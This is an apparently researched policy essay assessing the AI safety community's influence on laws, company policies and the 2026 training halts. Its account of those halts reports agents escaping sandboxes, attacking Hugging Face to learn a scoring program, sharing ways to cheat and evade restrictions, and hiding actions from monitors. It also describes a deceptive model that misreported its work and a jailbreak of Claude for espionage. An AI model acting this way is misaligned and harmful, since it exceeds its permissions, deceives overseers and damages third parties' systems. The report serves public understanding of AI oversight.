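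The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a model, to be able to shut the model down completely, and to hire an outside auditor. It would also have barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic leaders in Congress opposed the bill, while Elon Musk and Anthropic supported it (Los Angeles Times, *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, 2024). The bill passed both houses easily. When supporters and opponents agreed on neutral wording for a poll, Californians favoured it by 62% to 25%.

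Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and promised to keep working on the problem, including through legislation.

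Alexander did not believe these reasons. He thought rich donors with an interest in technology had swayed Newsom, though he offered no direct evidence. He also mocked the idea that Newsom would come back with something better. Senator Scott Wiener's office was more positive and claimed that the debate had forced the big AI companies to be specific about their safety measures. Campaigners often find some benefit like this in a defeat, but in this case there were further developments.

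### What survived in SB 53

Newsom set up a group of experts to recommend a policy. One of its three leaders was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow many of the group's recommendations. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with the Secure AI Project, a safety advocacy group.

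Legislators then weakened it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes and describes the result as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before the late cuts | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required before training | Developers must publish one | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
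| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | From 2030 | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees | Employees and contractors | Employees who deal with safety risks |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes | Yes |

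For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the highest penalty for a first offence fell from $100 million to $1 million. Legislators also raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million a year. At least one late change made the rules stricter by reducing the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

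Nobody has taken credit for the cuts. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Wiener's communications director said the cuts came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical advice, and Wiener spoke to TechNet, an industry association. When the reporter asked who had wanted which change, Wiener's office said it couldn't answer.

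Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

### Would California have done it anyway?

Members of the AI risk community were involved in SB 53 before it had a text and were still sponsoring it when it passed, as we would expect if the community helped to cause the law. The similarities between SB 53 and SB 1047 are close to conclusive evidence that it did. The two bills share an author, two sponsors, a computing threshold (10^26 operations during training) and a plan for CalCompute. A law that the governor's experts had designed from scratch would be unlikely to have all of these in common with SB 1047. The expert group existed because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and needed an alternative.

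However, many groups outside the community also supported SB 53. The supporters listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) include California's main labour federation, the state Democratic Party and the University of California, as well as Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University describes transparency as one of the AI policies with the most consensus. Someone might therefore have proposed a similar law without the AI risk community.

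The best evidence against this is the kind of AI laws that legislators passed when the community was not pushing them. The New York Times' *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025) noted that states already had dozens of AI laws by September 2025. Newsom had signed over a dozen AI bills in the month before his veto. Yet no state had a law aimed specifically at the most capable models until SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Without pressure from the community, legislators seem to turn to problems that voters can already see, such as deepfakes.

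New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, three months earlier. But safety advocates campaigned for that one too, so it isn't evidence that a legislature would pass such a bill without them.

Without the community, California would therefore probably not have had a law like SB 53 by the end of 2025, though it might have passed one later, particularly after the AI incidents of 2026. The stronger claim that the community dictated the law fails a hoop test, because its members wanted independent audits and stiffer penalties and got neither.

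### From a law to safer conduct

Getting a rule adopted is an intermediate outcome, because companies may not obey it and obeying it may not reduce harm. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and there is little evidence about whether companies are obeying it.

The law's effect is hard to judge partly because it mostly requires companies to do what they had already promised. Its sponsors argued that it demanded little compared with what large companies were doing voluntarily. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as an attempt to let the public enforce those voluntary commitments. If a company published a safety plan in 2025 and another in 2026, the law may have changed nothing, or it may have stopped the company from quietly giving up the practice.

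The new element is the penalty for large developers that mislead the public about catastrophic risk or ignore their own plans. Outsiders would struggle to notice either. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* predicted that catching a company would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

Another problem is that each company writes the rules that it must then follow, so it can write them vaguely. Fortune reported on an early dispute in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

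In 2027, California's attorney general and emergency services office will publish their first annual summaries of reports from whistleblowers and companies. Nobody has yet shown that SB 53 has reduced any harm.

### Letters, institutes and accords

None of the other government measures has clearly got further than changing what companies do.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Furthest stage with good evidence |
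|---|---|---|
| Letter calling for a six-month pause, 2023 | Expired without a pause | Public attention |
| British and American AI institutes | Both test models; both have new names | Companies repaired some faults |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Rule adopted, some companies promise to comply |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Rule adopted |
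| White House accord | Six companies signed in September 2026 | Promise made |

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did so. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Supporters say the letter made it respectable to worry about AI in public. That may be true, but ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and politicians were going to talk about AI anyway, so the rise in press coverage in 2023 is only weak evidence of the letter's influence.

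The community's part in the two institutes is easier to trace because it supplied some of the people. The British government chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay warning of a race to "God-like AI", to lead the taskforce that became its institute. The American institute made Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, its head of AI safety. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI and might have set up an institute without the community, but it perhaps would not have checked unreleased models for catastrophic abilities.

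The institutes' testing has also led to changes in a deployed product. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that British and American government testers had found security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, including one that let an attacker take control of a user's session, and that it had fixed them. The fixes probably made some attacks harder, though nobody has counted how many attacks failed as a result.

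The European Commission's first draft of its AI Act, in 2021, had no special duties for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute was among those who asked for some, and EU governments were working on them before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT can't fully explain why they were added. Makers of the most powerful models must now assess and reduce what the EU calls systemic risks, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those who don't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, while Meta refused. Signing doesn't prove that a company complies, and the fines are too new to provide much evidence.

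New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, was weakened before it became law. In September 2025 the San Francisco Public Press judged that the RAISE Act had withstood lobbying better than SB 53. At that point it allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators had agreed to bring it closer to the Californian law and cut the top fine to $3 million.

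The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord includes the outside scrutiny that campaigners had failed to keep in SB 53. They can claim some credit for keeping that idea under discussion, as Teles and Schmitt would expect. But Trump signed two months after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and weeks after he dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. The attack may have done more than the campaigners to persuade him.

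### The promise to stop

The community's influence is clearest in companies' own policies, but a company can easily undo it. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out stricter safeguards for each higher level of dangerous ability. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran the safeguards. The evaluation group now known as METR had helped develop the idea and was urging other companies to adopt it.

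OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. The order of events and the shared design, which links thresholds for dangerous abilities to safeguards, are good evidence that the idea spread from the community. The companies also had their own motives, since a promise about a future model requires little of them now and may help them avoid regulation.

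The policy did affect at least one launch. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against theft and against misuse for weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic kept to its policy, but shortly before the launch it had made the policy easier to keep by no longer requiring security against sophisticated insiders.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the original pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued mainly that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also said that thresholds had proved hard to measure and that no single company could provide some of the strongest safeguards. It replaced the pledge with a public safety roadmap and regular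 reports on the risks from its models.

Critics took this as proof that the pledge had never bound anyone. A promise to stop matters most when rivals are close and stopping is expensive, and Anthropic no longer promised to stop under those conditions. Transformer's headline was "The end of voluntary pauses". OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

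Anthropic's argument depends on how much its restraint would change what other companies do. Suppose its model carries a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's carries a separate 4% chance. If both go ahead, the combined risk is

1 − (0.97 × 0.96) = 0.069,

or 6.9%. If Anthropic stops and the rival carries on as before, the risk is 4%. Stopping would make the world less safe only if it raised the rival's risk above 6.9%, perhaps because the rival gained Anthropic's customers and staff or because nobody was left at the frontier to push for caution. That is possible, but Anthropic has not shown that the effect would be so large. Its critics have not shown that it would be small.

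SB 53 would not have kept the pledge in place. A large developer has to follow its published framework, but it can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law can therefore penalize a company for breaking a promise but not for withdrawing it. Even without the pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI both halted some work in the summer of 2026.

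### Powerless or too powerful?

Some critics think that the community has achieved nothing, while others think that it has captured the government. The first view seems wrong about policy. California's record makes it hard to believe that SB 53, the institutes and the company frameworks would all have come about anyway, and the repairs to OpenAI's agent and the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 are evidence that these measures changed some companies' conduct. Critics who say the community has achieved nothing have a stronger case if they mean that nobody has shown that any of these measures reduced harm.

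David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the opposite charge in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and held it mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture means that a company bends the rules to its own advantage. He would be right only if the rules burdened Anthropic's smaller competitors more than Anthropic. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, which excludes almost every start-up. OpenAI, Meta and Google also opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if big companies as a whole had been behind such laws. Sacks has a point in that Anthropic helped with the text of SB 53 and already did most of what the law requires, so it gave up little by supporting it.

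The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded, argues that a network of effective altruists used the Hugging Face attack to build support for slowing AI down. It points out that METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the attack, have employees and funders with ties to effective altruism, as do the groups behind an open letter from AI company staff that July. It also cites political donations, old accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum and past romances.

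Most of this would be true whether or not anyone had planned a campaign. People who have worried about AI for a decade tend to know one another, take money from the same few funders and say similar things when an AI system attacks a company. The Review's claim would be in doubt without these shared ties, but a network of people who simply agree would have them too. The Review also wrongly says that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded but doesn't run.

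The Review's best evidence concerns Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his statement on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three people reposted the statement within 15 minutes, including Encode's general counsel and Daniel Kokotajlo. Somebody had evidently prepared the publicity, which is normal for an announcement and doesn't show that anyone told Coxon what to think or arranged for him to resign. The Review also concedes that the policies the network wants might well reduce existential risk.

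Johnston replies that the accusation applies at least as well to the accusers. He collected more than 10,000 posts on X and found that accounts tied to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House had produced or amplified much of the attack on AI safety advocates after Coxon resigned. But some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry. Johnston is also not neutral, since he founded the Midas Project, which supported SB 53. His method shares the Review's weakness, because people with a common interest will post similar things without instructions.

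The community's results are a better test of whether it controls policy than its connections are. If it did control policy, it presumably would not have lost SB 1047, the audits in SB 53, most of New York's fines and Anthropic's pledge. Its opponents also have money. In August 2025, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz pledged $200 million to political groups that aim to elect politicians friendly to AI. The community looks like an interest group with good access and a mixed record, which is still reason enough to ask who pays for its work.

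## Has any dangerous AI development been stopped or slowed?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their training after their models acted outside their control, and OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to release within weeks. These are modest examples of companies stopping dangerous AI development. The training halts lasted from 11 days to several weeks, and most came after AI agents had already broken into other organisations' computers. It is unclear how much the AI risk community had to do with the halts.

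### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a task on their own, with reduced safeguards and no direct access to the internet. OpenAI reports that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, got online and entered other organisations' systems. METR's investigators found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

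A research prototype did most of this. OpenAI (2026) says it never meant to release that model and has since deactivated and encrypted it.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and caught agents going online without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The people on duty decided the test could continue, and two weeks later the agents attacked Hugging Face. As at the Davis-Besse reactor before the Three Mile Island accident, people noticed the fault but the warning led to nothing.

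### What stopped, and for how long

Four halts became public in the ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack.

| What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | Length | What changed | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training of OpenAI's next models for release (announced 18 August) | The Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra had critical hacking ability | OpenAI | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | The training, then the largest run |
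| Anthropic's riskier training environments and outside hacking tests (announced 31 August) | Its models had breached real organisations during tests | Anthropic | Several weeks for the training environments | New security and alignment measures | The paused environments |
| Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models (from 20 September) | An agent in training reached the internet | OpenAI | 11 days | Training without live internet; repairs to flaws | Training and internal use on 1 October, except for the model involved |
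| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | Poor results in internal safety tests | OpenAI | Permanent for that model | OpenAI turned to making later models safer | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days later |

OpenAI's August pause covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Other research and product work continued (Fortune, 2026). Straight after the attack, OpenAI had also stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let these jobs restart one by one. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure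 systems.

Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of its size. The new monitoring is a bigger commitment, since it needs computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI also set a rule that staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms is false.

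Anthropic's halt came after it admitted on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Anthropic could pause the riskier training environments, which are sets of simulated tasks in which a model practises, and keep training in others.

The September incident was less harmful but in some ways more embarrassing. OpenAI was training an agent to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. When its searches failed, the agent found a gap in the company's internet filters and used it to ask an outside chatbot. In its incident report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough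 for a stated use.

The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alarm. If this was an alarm of the most serious kind, they took at least five times as long as the August rule allowed. OpenAI then paused its other work with its most capable models and decided never to resume training the model that had escaped.

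An agency story run by NDTV dates the escape to 2 September, but it probably dropped the zero from 20 September, the date in OpenAI's incident report. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which dates the restart to 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began. That also puts the start of the pause on 20 September. The wider pause may have been slightly shorter than 11 days, because OpenAI stopped the affected run first and the other runs afterwards.

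During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents probe its own defences. It had kept a few outside connections after July for purposes such as logging, and the agents found flaws in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. When training restarted, OpenAI had cut off live internet access and given its models a stored copy of web pages to practise on. It plans to restore access once its safeguards are good enough, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company hasn't explained what would qualify.

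OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to power ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, after the model failed safety tests. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task.

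### Why did the companies stop?

OpenAI gave two reasons for the August pause, the attack and the preliminary evidence about Astra. The first is easy to believe because the company carried on in May and June, when it had evidence that agents were getting online and coordinating but there was no victim. It stopped after agents had broken into another company and the break-in was public.

The second reason gives the AI risk community a better claim to credit. OpenAI had already defined a critical level of hacking ability, in a framework of the kind that METR and others had promoted. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached that level and began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran it with tools. That requirement followed from the threshold, regardless of what had happened at Hugging Face. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold would have led to a pause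 without the attack.

METR and Redwood Research had a smaller part in OpenAI's August decision to pause than their prominence suggests. OpenAI had brought them in by late July to study the attack, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says their assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis. But they published their findings on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced the pause. They may have pressed for the pause in private, though neither side has published evidence of that.

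The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators later found several new weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs. The review is useful work of the kind that evaluators promise, but it concerns the quality of the safeguards and does not show that the evaluators caused a halt.

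OpenAI reports that the British institute AISI detected models taking unsanctioned actions during its evaluations and shut those evaluations down. This halted testing, not the development of a model.

Outsiders also made it harder for OpenAI to keep quiet. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd searched the open web for signs of misbehaving agents, without a tip-off, according to The Next Web. They found more than 15,000 edits on a German wiki for programmers, where OpenAI's agents had been swapping ways to cheat on tasks and evade restrictions since May. Reuters published the story on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the incident only then, according to Nolan (2026), although some employees said they had known about it for weeks. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,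 about agents "hijacking public websites".

Each of these steps has a date and a named actor, so we can be fairly confident that two people with an interest in AI safety set off a national news story and helped bring about a senator's inquiry. But no published document shows that reporters or senators made OpenAI react more strongly. OpenAI attributes the September pause to the escape of 20 September, as does TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

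Yet OpenAI had begun to react more strongly to warning signs. In June, it did not stop a test after an alarm about agents moving through its network. Twelve weeks later, it stopped nearly all work with its best models because an agent had asked a chatbot for help. In between, there had been a real victim, new safety rules, an outside investigation, hostile press and attention from Congress. These came so close together that we can't tell from one company's behaviour which mattered most.

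The case that the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, from AI company staff, influenced the August pause is weaker. The letter appeared in July, early enough to have had an effect, and OpenAI used the word "pacing" in the title of its announcement. Process tracing calls this "straw in the wind" evidence, meaning that it is suggestive but not conclusive. The announcement doesn't mention the letter, and OpenAI could have used the word because it was fashionable, without being persuaded by the people who made it so.

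In September, Dario Amodei and other chief executives made similar calls for a slowdown. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September with prompting them. These calls came too late to affect the August halts. They could have influenced the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but Jain cited that model's faults. If OpenAI had cancelled it to slow down in general, it would have had little reason to release another Astra seven weeks later.

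OpenAI must have considered its legal risk. Its agents had entered other people's systems, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. But we would expect its lawyers to worry whether or not they influenced the decision, so their worry is poor evidence that they did. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training. A company concerned only with its own liability probably wouldn't ask for more duties, though this one would also apply to OpenAI's rivals, so OpenAI wouldn't bear the cost alone.

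### Did the halts prevent harm?

The August halts at both companies came in response to intrusions that had already harmed Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic's models breached. The halts may have prevented further intrusions, but OpenAI's did not fix the underlying problem, since another agent got online on 20 September.

The September pause followed something closer to a near miss. The agent sent some questions to a chatbot, and nobody has reported any damage from them. During the pause, OpenAI's testers found ways out of its research systems that a more dangerous agent could have used, and the company fixed them. As with accident precursors at nuclear plants, the discovery let engineers close a path to an accident before one happened. We can't estimate how much harm this prevented without knowing how likely an agent was to find these ways out and what it would have done next.

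Cutting off internet access may matter more than the pause itself, because the barrier remains after training resumes. If it works, OpenAI's models in training should stop appearing on other people's websites, which outsiders like Von Arx can check.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most likely case of prevented harm, because OpenAI cancelled the model before customers had it. Someone could check by running both GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 through the tests that GPT-6.1 failed and publishing the scores side by side. If GPT-6.2 stays within its instructions much more reliably, the cancellation probably spared users some unauthorised actions and false reports. If it behaves about the same, the cancellation only delayed them by between 17 and 47 days, since GPT-6.1 was due at some point in October.

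Bloomberg (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more capable at complex professional work and reports that OpenAI released it days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Commercial pressure evidently remained, but that doesn't mean OpenAI lowered its standards, since the earlier model was cancelled under the same pressure.

OpenAI had also suspended a model earlier in 2026, with less publicity and better evidence. The model had taken misaligned actions during internal use, so OpenAI cut off its staff's access and built a new monitoring system. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model had connected to other computers belonging to the same employee, and tried to connect to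 colleagues' computers, without a good reason.

Unlike the more famous halts, this case has a proper before-and-after comparison. But the comparison is small, and OpenAI chose the situations and graded the results. The builders also knew what kind of misbehaviour they were trying to catch, so the system may do worse against new kinds.

### Did AI progress slow down?

A halt at one company might not slow the field. To check, we need a measure of what the best available model can do. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale.

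GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on its release in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, slightly above Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024. There was no visible slowdown up to that release, but most of the period came before any of the halts, and the September halts came after the release.

Even a complete stop would have been hard to see. At 14 points a year, two weeks are worth

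14 × 14/365 = 0.54 points,

and OpenAI's two training pauses together, at 25 days, are worth slightly less than one point. Epoch's own figure for an older model, o1, differs by 0.4 points between two editions of its table. The index therefore can't distinguish a two-week stop by the entire industry from a small revision of the data, let alone detect a partial stop by one company while its rivals carried on.

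Scores for models that OpenAI trained after 1 October could still show a larger or more lasting slowdown. The other evidence so far suggests otherwise, since METR estimated in November that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as it used to.

The new safeguards could have a longer effect than the pauses, because OpenAI has to keep paying for them. Suppose a company's computing power quadruples every year, and monitoring adds 20% to the cost of everything it does. The company then gets as much useful work done as it would have done earlier by

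ln 1.2 / ln 4 = 0.13 years,

or about 48 days. That is nearly twice as long as the two pauses together. It is also an upper limit under these assumptions, because OpenAI's 20% applies only to the work it monitors. The setback happens once, after which the company's computing power grows as fast as before. A slowdown of seven weeks would give safety researchers seven more weeks, which is worth having but would not change the course of the technology.

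### GPT-2, the model that was too dangerous to release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). It held back the full version before anybody was hurt, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a much smaller version first, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Dario Amodei was one of the researchers who worked on GPT-2.

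OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 delayed access to the full model by almost nine months, but another model of the same size was available after about six. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers at Brown University, published it in August 2019 and estimated that it had cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics had accused the company of seeking publicity, and the absence of widespread GPT-2 propaganda after the release seemed to prove them right. The preparedness paradox is a weaker defence here than usual, because everybody could observe what happened once the model was freely available. OpenAI's partners had used the delay to study misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text, but it is hard to believe that a few months of this work prevented widespread propaganda.

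GPT-2's staged release delayed access to a model that turned out to do little harm. OpenAI could not have been sure of that in February 2019, and waiting had few downsides. The release also showed that a company could publish a model in steps and check for problems between them. But it is very weak evidence that the delay prevented harm, and the copy from Brown shows how quickly others can undo one developer's restraint.

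### Catching people who misuse AI

Developers also stop individual users from misusing their models. This doesn't halt a model's development, and the model remains available to everyone else. But it can be more closely tied to preventing actual harm, because sometimes there is an identifiable attacker and a list of intended victims.

Anthropic reported the best-known case in November 2025. Two months earlier, it had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using it for espionage. The operators had told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company, and had broken the work into tasks that looked innocent one at a time. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts as it identified them, and notified the victims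 and the authorities.

The group had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them before Anthropic banned it. The ban came too late to prevent harm to those organisations, though it may have limited what the spies took. It might have prevented break-ins at the others, but some attacks had presumably already failed, partly because Claude sometimes invented passwords or claimed to have found secrets that were public. The group could also have continued with another company's model or ordinary hacking tools. Anthropic didn't publish the technical traces that would let other security teams check its account.

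In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortion case that went further before the company intervened. One criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In the same report, Anthropic said it had banned accounts linked to a North Korean malware campaign before they sent Claude any prompts. No harm had come from those accounts, so the ban is closer to prevention, provided that the people behind them didn't use another tool instead.

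OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that the people behind them were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster, not gaining new abilities. That is reassuring about the danger, but if AI gave attackers little extra help, banning them did little to stop them. In May 2024, OpenAI reported on five covert propaganda campaigns and rated none of them above the second of six levels on a scale of how far such campaigns spread. They had barely reached an audience before OpenAI removed them, and might never have reached one even if it had left them alone.

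The number of banned accounts doesn't show whether the bans reduced harm. To show that, someone would have to follow the attackers afterwards and find that they gave up, slowed down or did less damage than similar attackers who kept their accounts. AI companies can't see most of this, because an attacker who loses one account may open another under a false name or download an open model that no company can take back.

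## Has the community made the danger worse?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that halted some of their work in 2026, both exist partly because of people who feared advanced AI. Critics think this outweighs anything the AI risk community has done since. If its members brought dangerous AI forward by a year, a two-week pause makes up for very little of that time.

In 2010, very few people with money or scientific talent expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental tasks, to arrive soon. By warning about AGI, the community's members also advertised it. According to critics, they connected DeepMind's founders with an investor, frightened OpenAI's founders into starting a rival to DeepMind, paid part of OpenAI's early costs and provided most of Anthropic's initial funding. Some of them also developed the training method behind ChatGPT.

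In a January 2025 essay for Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that "AI Doomers" inspired OpenAI and other leading labs by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and immensely powerful. He thinks they are now repeating the mistake with governments, because a government that takes them seriously will develop AI for military use rather than regulate it to a halt. He also sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. If he is right about that, the community has failed by its own standards but may only have sped up the development of some useful software.

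People who expect the danger have also made this charge. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR.AI, says the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Another interviewee, Daniel Filan, says that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, we might think something was going wrong. Five of the 17 interviewees thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. The other 12 didn't necessarily disagree, since the subject may not have come up. One interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT made politicians pay attention.

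In 2025, a member of the safety community made the most detailed version of this argument, accusing Anthropic's founders of acting as "moderate accelerationists" since their days at OpenAI. He argued that scaling up OpenAI's language models and then founding a competitor each sped up AI more than anything they did later could offset. He admitted that his case was deliberately one-sided.

### Who introduced whom, and who paid

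Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of the founders and helping to connect the company with Thiel, who was also funding Yudkowsky's institute. Business Insider, relaying a New York Times report, says Hassabis approached Thiel at a party at Thiel's home. Thiel met the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

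Hassabis said he had been preparing for that meeting for a year. Someone that determined would probably have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky, though few other investors in 2010 would have backed a company that wanted to build AGI. Tallinn's part was smaller than some accounts suggest. He has said that he missed DeepMind's first funding round, invested in the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about $650 million, after which it didn't need the community's money.

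The link to OpenAI is better documented because two of its founders wrote down their reasons. Elon Musk praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following February, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and recommended the same book. In May he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They launched OpenAI that December.

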